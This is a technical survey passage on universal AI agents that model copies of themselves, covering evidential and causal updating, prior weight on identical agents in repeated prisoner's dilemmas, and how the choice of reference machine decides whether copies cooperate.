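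Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows that an agent can model itself without treating its own choices as evidence about what others will do. Its mixture over policies learns only from its actions, and its separate mixture over environments learns only from percepts. At each step, it chooses the action that would be best if it afterwards behaved as its policy mixture predicts. The mixture learns to predict these improved choices, and under certain conditions the agent converges to AIXI's unlimited planning. Meulemans and colleagues class Self-AIXI as a decoupled agent. By cooperating, it could become more confident that it is a cooperator, but this would not change its forecast of what its twin will do.

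### Programs, policies and shared parts

Two agents can be alike in several ways, and the way they are alike affects what one can infer about the other from its own choice. If they run the same program, they have the same policy, so they respond to the same history with the same probabilities. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that this is normal for software, since different people may use copies of one agent to act for them. Identical programs can still act differently if they randomize independently or have seen different histories.

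Different programs can have the same policy. For example, one might defect by a fixed rule and another after a long calculation. The degree of functional similarity depends on the weights of policies and environments, so two programs with the same policy count as the same hypothesis about behaviour.

A test that compares source code would treat these programs as different. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. If two players both submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another. But in their example of AI systems that manage two charitable funds, each system may need code for its own fund's causes, and any such difference would make both defect. They also describe a more robust program, which cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action.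 Both programs rely on access to the opponent's code, so cooperation doesn't require treating one's own choice as evidence.

The two funds could differ in most of their code but share the subroutine that decides whether to cooperate. One fund's choice would then be evidence about the other's exactly when that subroutine determines both actions. Systems trained with the same learning algorithm on similar data might be partly alike in this way.

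Agents can also act alike for unrelated reasons. Two strangers may each have defected a hundred times, one from caution and the other from greed. Their record is consistent with either a shared policy or two separate ones.

An agent's choice is evidence about an exact copy's choice when the agent is confident that their policies match but unsure what they will do. An agent already certain that both will defect learns nothing about its copy by defecting. If an agent puts all its weight on a single universe, then w(π, ν), w(π) and w(ν) all equal 1 and S is zero.

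### Does correlation reach beyond close copies?

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply without conferring. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. Each person receives $38 if everyone cooperates but only $5 if everyone defects. In one version, the letter says that the participants think in similar ways about strange decision problems. They need not be copies of one another, and each cares only about their own money.

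Oesterheld argues that a participant should cooperate if the similarity is strong enough. Cooperating costs the participant $5. If it raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by d, it raises the participant's expected income from them by $38d, so it pays once d exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With many participants, a weak resemblance to each can therefore be enough, whereas the two-player dilemma above required an increase of more than 50 points.

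Oesterheld also holds that people's decisions about whether to cooperate correlate with those of agents who have different values. Two agents could want quite different things and still reason in the same way about whether to help each other. The letter game doesn't establish that they do, because the letter simply tells the participants that they are similar. For a universal prior, the question is how much weight to give universes where agents share that part of their reasoning but little else.

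Even where such a correlation exists, it may have little practical effect. Oesterheld notes that we usually have other evidence about how people think and behave, so our own choices matter less as evidence. The paper therefore applies the argument mainly to distant agents whom we cannot observe.

### Evidential and causal updating

A coupled prior leads an agent to cooperate only if the agent also treats the action it is considering as evidence. Decision theorists disagree about whether it should. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcomes expected given that the agent takes it, while causal decision theory considers only the outcomes the action would cause.

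Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe the difference using a hidden state that can influence both the agent's action and what it observes. Both theories average over the possible states. When considering action a, the evidential agent gives state s the probability P(s | a), while the causal agent uses P(s). In the example above, the hidden state is which of the four universes the agent is in. The causal agent gives the other agent a 0.5 probability of cooperating, whichever action it considers. Its expected payoff is therefore 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it defects despite its coupled prior.

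Evidential reasoning can also go wrong. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. An agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. The evidential agent refuses, because petting the kitten would be evidence that it is infected. The causal agent pets the kitten, which Everitt and colleagues consider the better choice.

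As in the twin problem, a hidden factor influences both the choice and something the agent cares about. Here that factor is an infection, whereas in the twin problem it is the policy that makes the choice. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, tries to use only connections that run through the decision procedure itself. Meulemans and colleagues leave it aside, partly because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

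Causal reasoning does worse than evidential reasoning in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The evidential agent takes only the closed box and usually ends up richer. In a variant by Everitt and colleagues, the agent may look inside the closed box first. The evidential agent declines, because it would take both boxes once it knew the contents. Similarly, in the twin problem, an agent that saw its twin's move before choosing would gain a point by defecting, whichever move it saw.

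When an evidential agent faces many decisions, it also has to choose how much of its future behaviour to use as evidence. An action-evidential agent uses only its next action, and a policy-evidential agent uses its whole plan. Suppose the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before any kitten appears. The action-evidential agent goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent notices that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and stays at home. Causal theory has only one version, because planned interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state.

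Meulemans and colleagues adopt the action-evidential version because it allows forms of cooperation that causal theory does not, and because it suits current AI models that predict sequences, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. These are reasons to study such agents, but they do not settle whether evidential reasoning is correct. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither causal nor evidential theory is the final answer, and add that their causal graphs leave out the logical link between the moves of an agent and an opponent with the same source code. A coupled prior can represent that link as a correlation.

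### Ortega's objection

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, argues that an agent should never treat its own actions as evidence. Like Meulemans and colleagues, Ortega starts with a universal prior over programs that produce both actions and observations. But the agent updates each program's weight only when an observation arrives, according to how well the program predicted it given the history and the action.

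The main argument against an agent updating on its own actions is that this can change its beliefs when it has learned nothing new about the world. If two programs agree on how the world responds to every action but disagree on which actions the agent will take, updating on an action would favour the program that predicted it better. Ortega's agent chooses by sampling from its mixture's predictions of its own actions. If it also updated on those actions, a choice made by chance would make the same choice more likely next time.

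A planning agent would not have this particular problem. The two programs make the same predictions about the world, so moving weight between them doesn't change the expected reward of any action. The argument also assumes away the disputed case, in which a coupled prior allows universes that differ in the agent's action to differ in what other agents do as well. The agent's action may then carry information about those other agents.

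The objection has more force when the agent's hypotheses misdescribe how it chooses. When the agent updates on its own action, it uses the probability each universe gave to that action. If the agent chooses by planning and none of its universes contains such a planner, those probabilities can mislead it. Joint AIXI can fail partly because of mispredicted actions. Under Ortega's rule, mispredicted actions would not affect the weights. Reflective oracles and the RUI address the problem differently, by including the planner among the hypotheses. This does not resolve the philosophical disagreement about whether a choice is an event inside the universe or an intervention on it.

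The positions differ on past actions as well as the one under consideration:

| | Are past actions evidence? | Is the action under consideration evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| **Action-evidential agent** | Yes | Yes |
| **Causal agent of Everitt and colleagues** | Yes | No |
| **Ortega's agent** | No | No |

Coupling still lets Ortega's agent learn how to act by watching others, though it cannot learn about others from its own actions. With the weights in the example, the agent cooperates with probability 0.5, because it samples an action instead of maximising reward. If it then sees the other cooperate, universes where the other defects drop out, and 0.8 of the remaining weight is on universes where the agent cooperates too. If the same policies apply to another round, the agent now cooperates with probability 0.8.

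### The copying environment

A standard agent can also cooperate with its twin without treating any action as evidence. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, such an agent considers various ordinary opponents and one unusual environment, which copies the agent's current move and presents it as the other player's. The example uses a repeated game, but one round is enough to show how this works.

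Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.6 to the copying environment and 0.4 to an opponent who cooperates half the time. If the agent cooperates, the other agent cooperates with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it defects, the probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. These are the same probabilities as in the coupled example, so cooperation is again worth 1.6 and defection 1.4. But this agent falsely believes that its cooperation may cause the other agent's.

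The agent can hold this belief only if it does not already know that both players move independently, since knowing this would rule out the copying environment. Meulemans and colleagues show that when agents must learn how their environment works, standard agents and agents with coupled beliefs have the same possible subjective equilibria. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to beliefs that its experience does not contradict.

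Everitt and colleagues found a related ambiguity in causal decision theory. A modeller can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the uncertainty about them as chance in the environment. This doesn't change the probabilities of actions and percepts, so evidential agents behave as before. But the causal agent now behaves like the action-evidential one, because there is only one possible hidden state and its action can't be evidence about which state it is in. They know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

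Meulemans and colleagues consider a large weight on the copying environment ad hoc, but they think simplicity can justify a large weight on identical agents. Simplicity doesn't separate the two so clearly, because a program that repeats its input can be very short. A private coin toss would distinguish them better. If the agent lets the coin choose its move, the copying environment will still match it every time, while a twin that tosses its own coin will match only half the time. A single mismatch therefore refutes the copying environment but is compatible with the other agent having the same policy.

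## How much prior weight on identical agents does cooperation need?

In the examples so far, we assumed the agent put enough weight on universes where the other agent acts as it does. Meulemans and colleagues calculate how much weight two identical agents need to cooperate when they don't know they are identical. The answer depends on the copy weight α and on how much evidence of similarity the agents' shared history can provide.

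### The game and the prior

Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Each agent sees what the other did in every past round. Both care only about their reward in the current round, so neither cooperates to build a reputation or avoid retaliation, and past rounds matter only as evidence.

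The prior works like a draw in two steps. The agent's own policy comes from a list of deterministic policies, each with a positive weight. Then, with probability α, the other agent gets the same policy. With probability 1 − α, the other agent's policy comes from a second, independent draw from the list. Call these the copy hypothesis and the stranger hypothesis. (A stranger can draw the same policy by luck, so the total probability of identical policies is somewhat higher than α.)

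For every history of play, the list must contain one policy that fits the history and then cooperates forever, and another that fits it and then defects forever. Then the agent never has to condition on an action with probability zero.

### What a run of defections reveals

Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy from the list defects in each of the first k rounds when the other agent does too. Then m_0 is 1, and m_k never rises as k grows, because each further round can only rule policies out. It therefore approaches a limit, m_∞, which is the total weight of the policies that keep defecting for as long as the other agent does. This limit is above zero because the list includes the policy of always defecting.

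Under the copy hypothesis, k rounds of mutual defection have probability m_k, because if one policy defects throughout, its duplicate does too. Under the stranger hypothesis, two independent draws must both produce such a policy, which has probability m_k². By Bayes' rule, the odds of copy against stranger are now:

α × m_k : (1 − α) × m_k² = α : (1 − α) × m_k

The shared history therefore multiplies the odds of the copy hypothesis by 1/m_k, so rarer behavior is stronger evidence that the two agents share a policy. The odds double if half of all policies, by weight, would have defected so far, and increase a thousandfold if only one in a thousand would have.

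These odds don't change when the agent considers its next action. Both hypotheses use the same list of possible policies for the agent, with the same weights, so they predict its action equally well. But under the copy hypothesis, the action reveals what the other agent is about to do.

### The threshold

Let c be the current probability of the copy hypothesis, and p the probability that a stranger with this history would cooperate next. The expected rewards are:

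- Cooperating: 2c + (1 − c) × 2p
- Defecting: c + (1 − c) × (1 + 2p)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates when c is greater than 1/2. Cooperating with a copy gains one point, as does defecting against a stranger. The gain from defecting is the same whatever the stranger does, so p doesn't matter.

From the odds above, c exceeds 1/2 when α is greater than (1 − α) × m_k. Rearranging gives the threshold:

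α > m_k ÷ (1 + m_k)

In the first round m_0 is 1, so the threshold is 1/2. With these payoffs, an agent that meets another only once must already think the other is more likely than not to be its copy in order to cooperate. In a repeated game a lower copy weight can be enough, because m_k may fall far enough to bring the threshold below α.

Meulemans and colleagues derive the same threshold for a standard agent that gives weight α to the environment that copies its moves. Every matching move has probability 1 in that environment, while an ordinary opponent produces k defections with probability m_k. After k matching defections, the odds of the copying environment against an ordinary opponent are therefore again α : (1 − α) × m_k.

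### Two copy weights, two outcomes

As an illustration, suppose m_k = 0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−k). A tenth of the weight is on policies that always defect against a defector. Half of the remaining weight drops out in each round because it belongs to policies that cooperate in that round.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m_k | Copy weight needed to cooperate next | Probability of copy, starting from α = 0.2 | Probability of copy, starting from α = 0.05 |
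|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.091 | (they now cooperate) | 0.34 |

With α = 0.2, the agents defect for three rounds. By then each thinks the other is probably its copy, and both cooperate in round four. They switch in the same round because they have the same prior and the same history.

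The simultaneous switch to cooperation is strong evidence that the agents are copies. Policies that defect exactly three times and then cooperate have a total weight of only about 0.056, so two strangers would rarely make this change together. After round four, the probability of the copy hypothesis rises from 0.54 to 0.82. Further matching moves can only raise it, so the agents cooperate from then on.

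With α = 0.05, the agents defect forever. Each agent's probability that it faces a copy rises from 0.05 towards a limit of about 0.34, well below 1/2. Although the agents are copies, each earns 1 point per round instead of the 2 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

### Why more evidence doesn't help

Mutual defection can multiply the odds of the copy hypothesis by at most 1/m_∞, which is 10 in this example. An agent with α = 0.05 starts with odds of 1 to 19, so its odds can't exceed 10 to 19 however long it plays. Once the agent has ruled out the policies that would have stopped defecting, every remaining stranger behaves exactly like a copy, so further rounds provide almost no evidence.

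Since m_∞ is always above zero, some copy weights are too small to recover from. Weighting policies by simplicity makes this problem worse, because always defecting takes a very short program. If that policy alone has a weight of 1/32, a record of mutual defection can multiply the odds by at most 32, and cooperation requires a copy weight above 1/33. An agent that started with α at one in a million could never reach cooperation.

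This is a serious failure of correction, but it doesn't show up in the agent's predictions of what actually happens. The agent is wrong only about what would accompany its cooperation, and it never cooperates. With α = 0.05, the mixture gives the endless run of mutual defection a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1² = 0.0145, so its total prediction loss over all time, including on the agent's own moves, is about 6 bits. The lost reward, however, grows by a point every round without limit.

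Meulemans and colleagues point out that mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both subjective equilibria in this setting, and that the prior determines which one the agents reach.

Prior weights affect what an agent learns to predict much less than they affect whether it cooperates. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) compares an agent with a single prior over actions and percepts to one with separate priors over its policy and its environment. With a reflective oracle, the probabilities that the two assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor, and Wyeth calls the choice between them "essentially just an inductive bias". The probabilities under the priors with α = 0.2 and α = 0.05 also differ by at most a factor of four for any history, but one prior leads to permanent cooperation and the other to permanent defection. Wyeth expected that learning from one's own actions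 would affect play against copies, but had not yet studied such games.

### The cost of too much copy weight

An agent can also give too much weight to the copy hypothesis. Suppose it has α = 0.6 and meets a stranger who always defects. It cooperates in the first round and gets 0, one point less than it would have got by defecting. Two copies of a deterministic policy can't make different moves after the same history, so this one mismatch refutes the copy hypothesis. The agent defects from then on, so it loses only that one point.

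This agent loses more against a stranger who always cooperates. Their moves match in every round, so the agent grows more confident that it has met its copy, and it keeps cooperating for 2 points when defecting would earn it 3. It loses a point per round forever, as real copies do when their copy weight is too low. In both cases, the agent never tries the other move, which is the only way it could discover its mistake.

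### Other payoffs

A probability of 1/2 is the dividing line only for these particular rewards. In general, a prisoner's dilemma has a reward R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator, with T > R > P > S. Against a copy, cooperating gains R − P. Against a stranger, it loses T − R if the stranger cooperates and P − S if the stranger defects. The agent should cooperate when:

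c × (R − P) > (1 − c) × [p × (T − R) + (1 − p) × (P − S)]

Leike and colleagues use payoffs of 3/4 for mutual cooperation, 1/4 for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Cooperating with a copy now gains 1/2, while cooperating with a stranger loses 1/4 either way. The agent therefore cooperates when c exceeds 1/3, and the threshold on the copy weight becomes:

α > m_k ÷ (2 + m_k)

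With the same illustrative m_k, the threshold starts at 0.33, falls to 0.22, 0.14 and 0.10 after one, two and three rounds, and approaches a limit of 0.048. Agents with α = 0.2 now defect for two rounds instead of three. Agents with α = 0.05, who defected forever under the first set of payoffs, now defect for eight rounds and then cooperate for good. A copy weight that is too low for cooperation in one game can therefore be high enough in another, even though agents have the same evidence and beliefs after any given number of defections in both.

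In both of these games, T − R equals P − S, so p cancels. If the payoffs are instead T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold for c also depends on what the agent expects strangers to do. Cooperation requires c to exceed 1/3 if the agent expects strangers to defect, but 1/2 if it expects them to cooperate, because defecting gains more against a stranger who cooperates.

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* makes a related point about players who may be altruistic.

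This 2026 paper argues that altruism itself does less to sustain cooperation than players' beliefs about each other's altruism and how well those beliefs withstand doubt. The agents here are entirely selfish, and the belief that matters is about whether they share a policy.

The switch from defection to cooperation is abrupt partly because each agent has only two actions. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models cooperation between distant agents with different values as a bargaining problem. In several of its toy examples, the gains from trade shrink as the agents' belief in each other falls.

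### What the example assumes

The agents evaluate actions evidentially. A causal agent would defect at any copy weight, even α = 1.

They also don't value future rewards. Agents that do can cooperate for ordinary strategic reasons, without any belief in copies, as in the repeated game of Leike and colleagues. They might also cooperate once as an experiment. An agent that has reached a probability of 0.34 under the original payoffs would lose about 0.3 points in expectation from a single trial, which could be worth it to find out whether the other agent matches it.

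The policies on the list are deterministic, so an agent can predict a copy's move perfectly from its own. Suppose instead that every policy intends either to cooperate or to defect but does the opposite 10% of the time, independently for each agent, and that the two intentions are equally likely. If the other agent is a copy, cooperating now raises the probability that it cooperates from 0.18 to 0.82, a difference of 0.64 instead of 1. With the original payoffs, cooperation then requires c to exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.78. If the error rate is above about 15%, the agent won't cooperate even if it is certain that the other agent is a copy.

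The example avoids the grain of truth problem because the agents' behaviour is simple. They either defect forever or defect for a while and then cooperate forever, and the list already contains policies that do this. The example therefore doesn't need a reflective oracle, but a richer game might.

Finally, the agents have the same prior and break ties in the same way. With α = 0.5, the two actions are equally good in the first round. If one agent broke the tie by cooperating and the other by defecting, the mismatch would refute the copy hypothesis, and both would defect from then on. Different copy weights can have the same effect. If one agent has α = 0.2 and an otherwise identical agent has α = 0.3, both defect for two rounds. In round three the second agent cooperates, but the first needs one more round and defects, so both defect from then on.

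## How far does the choice of reference machine change the agent's beliefs?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, we could choose α freely. With a Solomonoff prior, the agent's copy weight is instead the total weight of all the programs for universes in which both players run the same policy, and that total depends on the reference machine. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that basing the prior on program length replaces one arbitrary choice with two others, the machine and the code that turns programs into bit strings.

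### What a copy costs

The following calculation is this report's own. It uses a simplified machine on which every program for a two-player universe has three parts: a description of the game, a program for the agent's policy, and a part that specifies the other player. When the machine reaches the last part, it reads c bits. If they are all zeros, it runs the agent's program again as the other player. Otherwise it ignores those bits and reads a separate program for the other player. The calculation assumes that:

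- a program of L bits has weight 2^(−L), and a universe's weight is the sum over all its programs;
- policy programs mark their own end, and their weights add up to 1;
- no other programs for these universes have enough weight to matter, which leaves out partners who share only a subroutine.

Suppose c is 5 and the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits. Specifying the other player takes only 5 bits if it is a copy of the agent, but 1,000 bits if it runs a particular different policy of the same length. The universe with the copy is therefore about 2^995 times as probable as the one with the different policy.

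This makes a copy look almost certain, but the alternative to a copy is every possible stranger, not one particular stranger. There are vastly many 1,000-bit strangers, and many shorter ones. Since the weights of all policy programs add up to 1, strangers together get whatever share the copy instruction leaves over. Five random bits are all zeros with probability 1/32, so copies get 1/32 and strangers get 31/32. In general:

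α = 2^(−c)

The length of the agent's own policy cancels out because the agent's program appears once in every universe, whoever the other player is. A ten-bit policy and a million-bit policy therefore have the same copy weight. The policy's complexity has only minor effects. For instance, a stranger is more likely to match a simple policy by luck. If some policy programs get stuck and never act, strangers get less weight and α rises. Halving their weight has about the same effect as shortening the copy instruction by one bit.

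The degree of functional similarity, S, changes little with c. For the 1,000-bit policy and its copy, S is 995 bits if c is 5 and 970 bits if c is 30. Meulemans and colleagues prove that S has no upper limit under any Solomonoff prior, so their result holds in both cases, even though α is 1/32 in the first and about one in a billion in the second.

The number c has to cover everything involved in running a program again. The machines in this theory usually read their input once, from left to right, so the machine must have stored the agent's program while reading it. It then has to start a second run with separate memory and give that run the history with the two players' moves swapped, so that it matches what the other player sees. A language with reusable functions might do this in a few bits, while a more primitive one would need code for each step. If the universe contains many programs,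 the instruction must also identify the right one, and picking one out of a thousand takes about ten bits.

### Two machines, opposite behaviour

Two copies eventually cooperate if α exceeds m_∞ ÷ (1 + m_∞), where m_∞ is the weight of the policies that always defect against a defector. Suppose m_∞ is 2^(−10), so the threshold is 1/1,025. Suppose also, as before, that half of the remaining weight drops out in each round of mutual defection.

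| Copy instruction | Copy weight | What two copies do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1/32 | Defect for 5 rounds, then cooperate |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | Defect for 20 rounds, then cooperate |
| 11 bits | 1/2,048 | Defect forever |
| 30 bits | About 1 in a billion | Defect forever |

Mutual defection can provide at most ten bits of evidence that the other player is a copy, so it can offset a copy instruction of up to ten bits. With a 30-bit instruction, even endless mutual defection leaves the probability of a copy at about one in a million.

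The outcome therefore depends on whether "run the same program again" or "always defect" has the shorter code on the given machine. Both take very little code, and changing the machine can easily change which is shorter.

The invariance theorem allows this, within one limit. A program on the 30-bit machine could begin with an interpreter for the 5-bit machine and then use that machine's 5-bit copy instruction, so copying can take 30 bits only if the interpreter takes at least 25. But the theorem requires only that the interpreter have some fixed length, and an interpreter can easily be longer than 25 bits, which is about three characters of text.

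25 bits makes little difference to prediction. The total prediction losses of the two mixtures differ by at most 25 bits on any history, and by only about five bits on an endless run of mutual defection. But two copies that use the 30-bit machine each lose a point per round forever.

### Building a machine that makes an agent dogmatic

Neither of these machines was designed to cause trouble. The dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter show what a deliberate choice can do. To build one, they take any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ over environments, and define a new environment ν that produces the same percepts as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν gives zero reward forever. They then form a new mixture, where ε is a small positive number:

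ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The new mixture is still universal, because every environment keeps ε/2 times its old weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent stays 99% sure that any departure from π would end all reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it values a departure at less than 0.01, and it follows π as long as it expects π to yield more than that.

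The machine behind this prior is close to the original by the usual standard. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the original machine on the new one takes at most ⌈−log₂ ε⌉ extra bits, which is seven bits for ε = 0.01.

They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that lives for m steps. If there are two possible actions, the machine treats the first m bits of each program as a key and reverses the agent's action at each step where the key has a 1. All keys are equally probable, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. Every policy is therefore optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

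These constructions undermine the claims that AIXI is optimal. One claim uses Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is a policy's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test's prior uses the same reference machine as AIXI. But whatever machine the test uses, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it is built on a different machine. A policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test uses a suitable machine.

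AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is. For any policy and a supposedly better rival, there is a history after which the two act differently. Some environment leads to that history and then always rewards the original policy and never rewards the rival.

Agents with hypotheses about universes have the same weakness. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the best response. They add that coupling may worsen the problem, because an agent can treat its own departure from a policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. In the twin problem, an agent might believe that only agents with defecting partners cooperate. It would then defect and never find out whether this belief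 was true.

A short horizon protects against some dogmatic priors. Leike and Hutter note that an AIXI that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, because threats of later punishment can't deter it. The players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have an equally short horizon, but it doesn't help them, because their mistaken belief is about the current round. Someone who predicts a binary sequence also learns each time what the other answer would have earned, while a player who defects never learns whether its partner would have matched its cooperation.

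### Theorem 5.33: a pessimistic model of oneself

The choice of machine can also mislead an agent about its own future behaviour. Some of the agents that Meulemans and colleagues study plan a fixed number of steps, k, and assume that afterwards they will act as their mixture predicts. Self-AIXI does this with k = 1. By Theorem 5.33, for any fixed k there is a computable environment and a reference machine with which such an agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though its mixture contains a grain of truth. The theorem holds with any oracle, and for both coupled and decoupled agents. It refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic classes of hypotheses could cause this failure.

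The proof uses an environment with two actions, up and down. Here is a version for k = 1, with each step's reward counting for 0.9 times as much as the one before:

- Playing up earns 0.85 per step, as long as the agent has never played down.
- After the agent has played down once, up earns nothing.
- Down earns nothing the first time, then 1 for every further consecutive down.

On a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, playing up forever is worth 0.85 and playing down forever is worth 0.9, so the best policy is to play down. But suppose the agent's mixture predicts that the agent will play up from the next step onwards. The agent then expects no reward, now or later, from playing down once, so it plays up. This confirms the prediction, and the agent faces the same choice at the next step.

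Meulemans and colleagues produce this self-model by choosing a machine with very short codes for several programs that describe an agent playing up forever in this environment. Since k downs in a row would refute all of those programs, the agent's predictions would then depend on the remaining programs. So for every other program, the machine also has a much shorter code for a modified version that returns to up after k downs. The mixture then predicts up even after the agent has played down k times.

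An agent with the same beliefs that planned over an infinite future would choose down. Agents that keep extending their horizon also escape this trap in the long run. But better planning would not help the players with a 30-bit copy instruction, because they already choose the best action given their beliefs.

### Encodings and oracles

Even with the reference machine fixed, the agent's beliefs depend on how each program is written as a string of bits, because complexity is defined on strings. A code that gives short strings to programs that duplicate their parts makes copies more probable, just as a different machine would.

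The codes for actions and percepts also affect an agent's predictions, and so its estimates of value. Suppose a game's three actions, cooperate, defect and leave, have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. A program that prints random bits then cooperates half the time. If cooperate and defect swap codewords, the same program cooperates only a quarter of the time. The codes can also affect the length of a program for two identical agents. If 0 means "cooperate" when the agent acts but "defect" when it observes the other player, the program has to include a translation.

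With a reflective oracle, the agent's beliefs also depend on an arbitrary choice about how to complete programs that get stuck. If a short program never prints anything, the oracle can complete its output so that the two players always match, or so that they never do. The RUI avoids this, but it still depends on the machine and the codes.

### Can we restrict the choice?

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* reports the usual reply, which rests on a theorem that predictions converge as data accumulate. This reply doesn't help when the data stop being informative, as they do after a long run of mutual defection. The advice in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* to supply earlier knowledge is more promising. With the 30-bit machine, two copies are about 20 bits short of cooperation after a long run of defection. They could close that gap if each had also seen the other make the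 same choice as itself in about 20 unrelated situations where a stranger would have matched only half the time. A library of physics would add more data but little information about the partner.

Another reply is to allow only "natural" machines. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concedes that there is no agreed formal definition of "natural", and that looking for a natural encoding instead does not solve the core problem. Leike and Hutter suggest treating the machines behind their bad priors as unnatural. The indifference machine is easy to recognise as unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, but a 30-bit copy instruction is a less obvious defect.

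In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily other machines can simulate them. His idea was to calculate how likely each machine is to simulate each other one, given the lengths of the interpreters, and to look for weights that this process leaves unchanged. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no such weights exist.

Hutter suggested in 2005 that the machine should have a short interpreter on some reference machine. One could also require the reference machine to have a short interpreter on the chosen machine. Setting a maximum length for these interpreters would make the requirement exact and limit how many bits copying takes. If copying takes 5 bits on the reference machine, and every permitted machine can run the reference machine with at most 5 extra bits, copying never takes more than about 10. This limit would be extremely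 strict, since there are only 32 strings of five bits, but it would still allow some dogmatic priors, because five extra bits are enough to build one when ε is 1/32. Leike and Hutter both object that the requirement only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the reference machine.

Instead of choosing one universal machine, an agent could average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* does this with a hyperprior, which is a prior over universal machines. The paper proves that these averages are exactly the Solomonoff priors, the same set of priors that single machines give. Averaging therefore rules out none of these priors, and the agent still has to make an arbitrary choice of hyperprior.

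Averaging over machines can still give copies enough weight. If an agent gives half its hyperprior to the 5-bit machine and half to the 30-bit machine, its copy weight is about 1/64, far above the threshold of 1/1,025. A little over 3% on the 5-bit machine would be enough. The agent doesn't need to know which machine is right, as long as it gives enough weight to one that describes copies in few bits. It can also update the hyperprior on separate observations, such as records of earlier games between other agents, to learn how common copies are. The paper shows that the extra prediction loss from not knowing the source of such data stays below a fixed number of bits, which depends on the hyperprior.

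*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because it stands out. Each person could still write programs in a preferred language and count the interpreter as part of their background knowledge. The paper argues that a suitable machine makes the hidden constants in its theorems small, so the specific choice matters little. Agreement would also help copies and near-copies, because two players with different copy weights can start cooperating in different rounds and conclude that they are strangers. But everyone could agree on a machine with a 30-bit copy instruction. Small constants in theorems about prediction don't prevent that, because a one-bit difference can be enough to change what the players do.

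The remaining option is to accept a poor prior and make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that explores enough for its average performance to approach the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. To do so, it must sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because it then does as well as any agent could from there.

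For the players with the 30-bit machine, exploring would mean giving up a point for a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a point in every later round. If strangers keep defecting regardless, exploring is worthwhile only if the game will last about a million more rounds. The players would also have to explore in the same round. If each picked its round at random, one would probably cooperate while the other defected, and both would wrongly conclude that they were not copies.

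## Have trained agents learned to recognise and use similarity?

For an ideal agent, the reference machine helps determine how strongly it expects to meet copies of itself. A trained agent has no reference machine, and its expectations come from its training data, its learning algorithm and, if it is a language model, its prompt. Experimenters can vary all of these and test whether agents cooperate more when they are more similar. But agents also cooperate for other reasons, such as expecting something in return or imitating what people write about cooperation.

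### Agents that see a similarity score

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues had pairs of neural networks play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each network received a noisy number measuring how differently the two policies behave.

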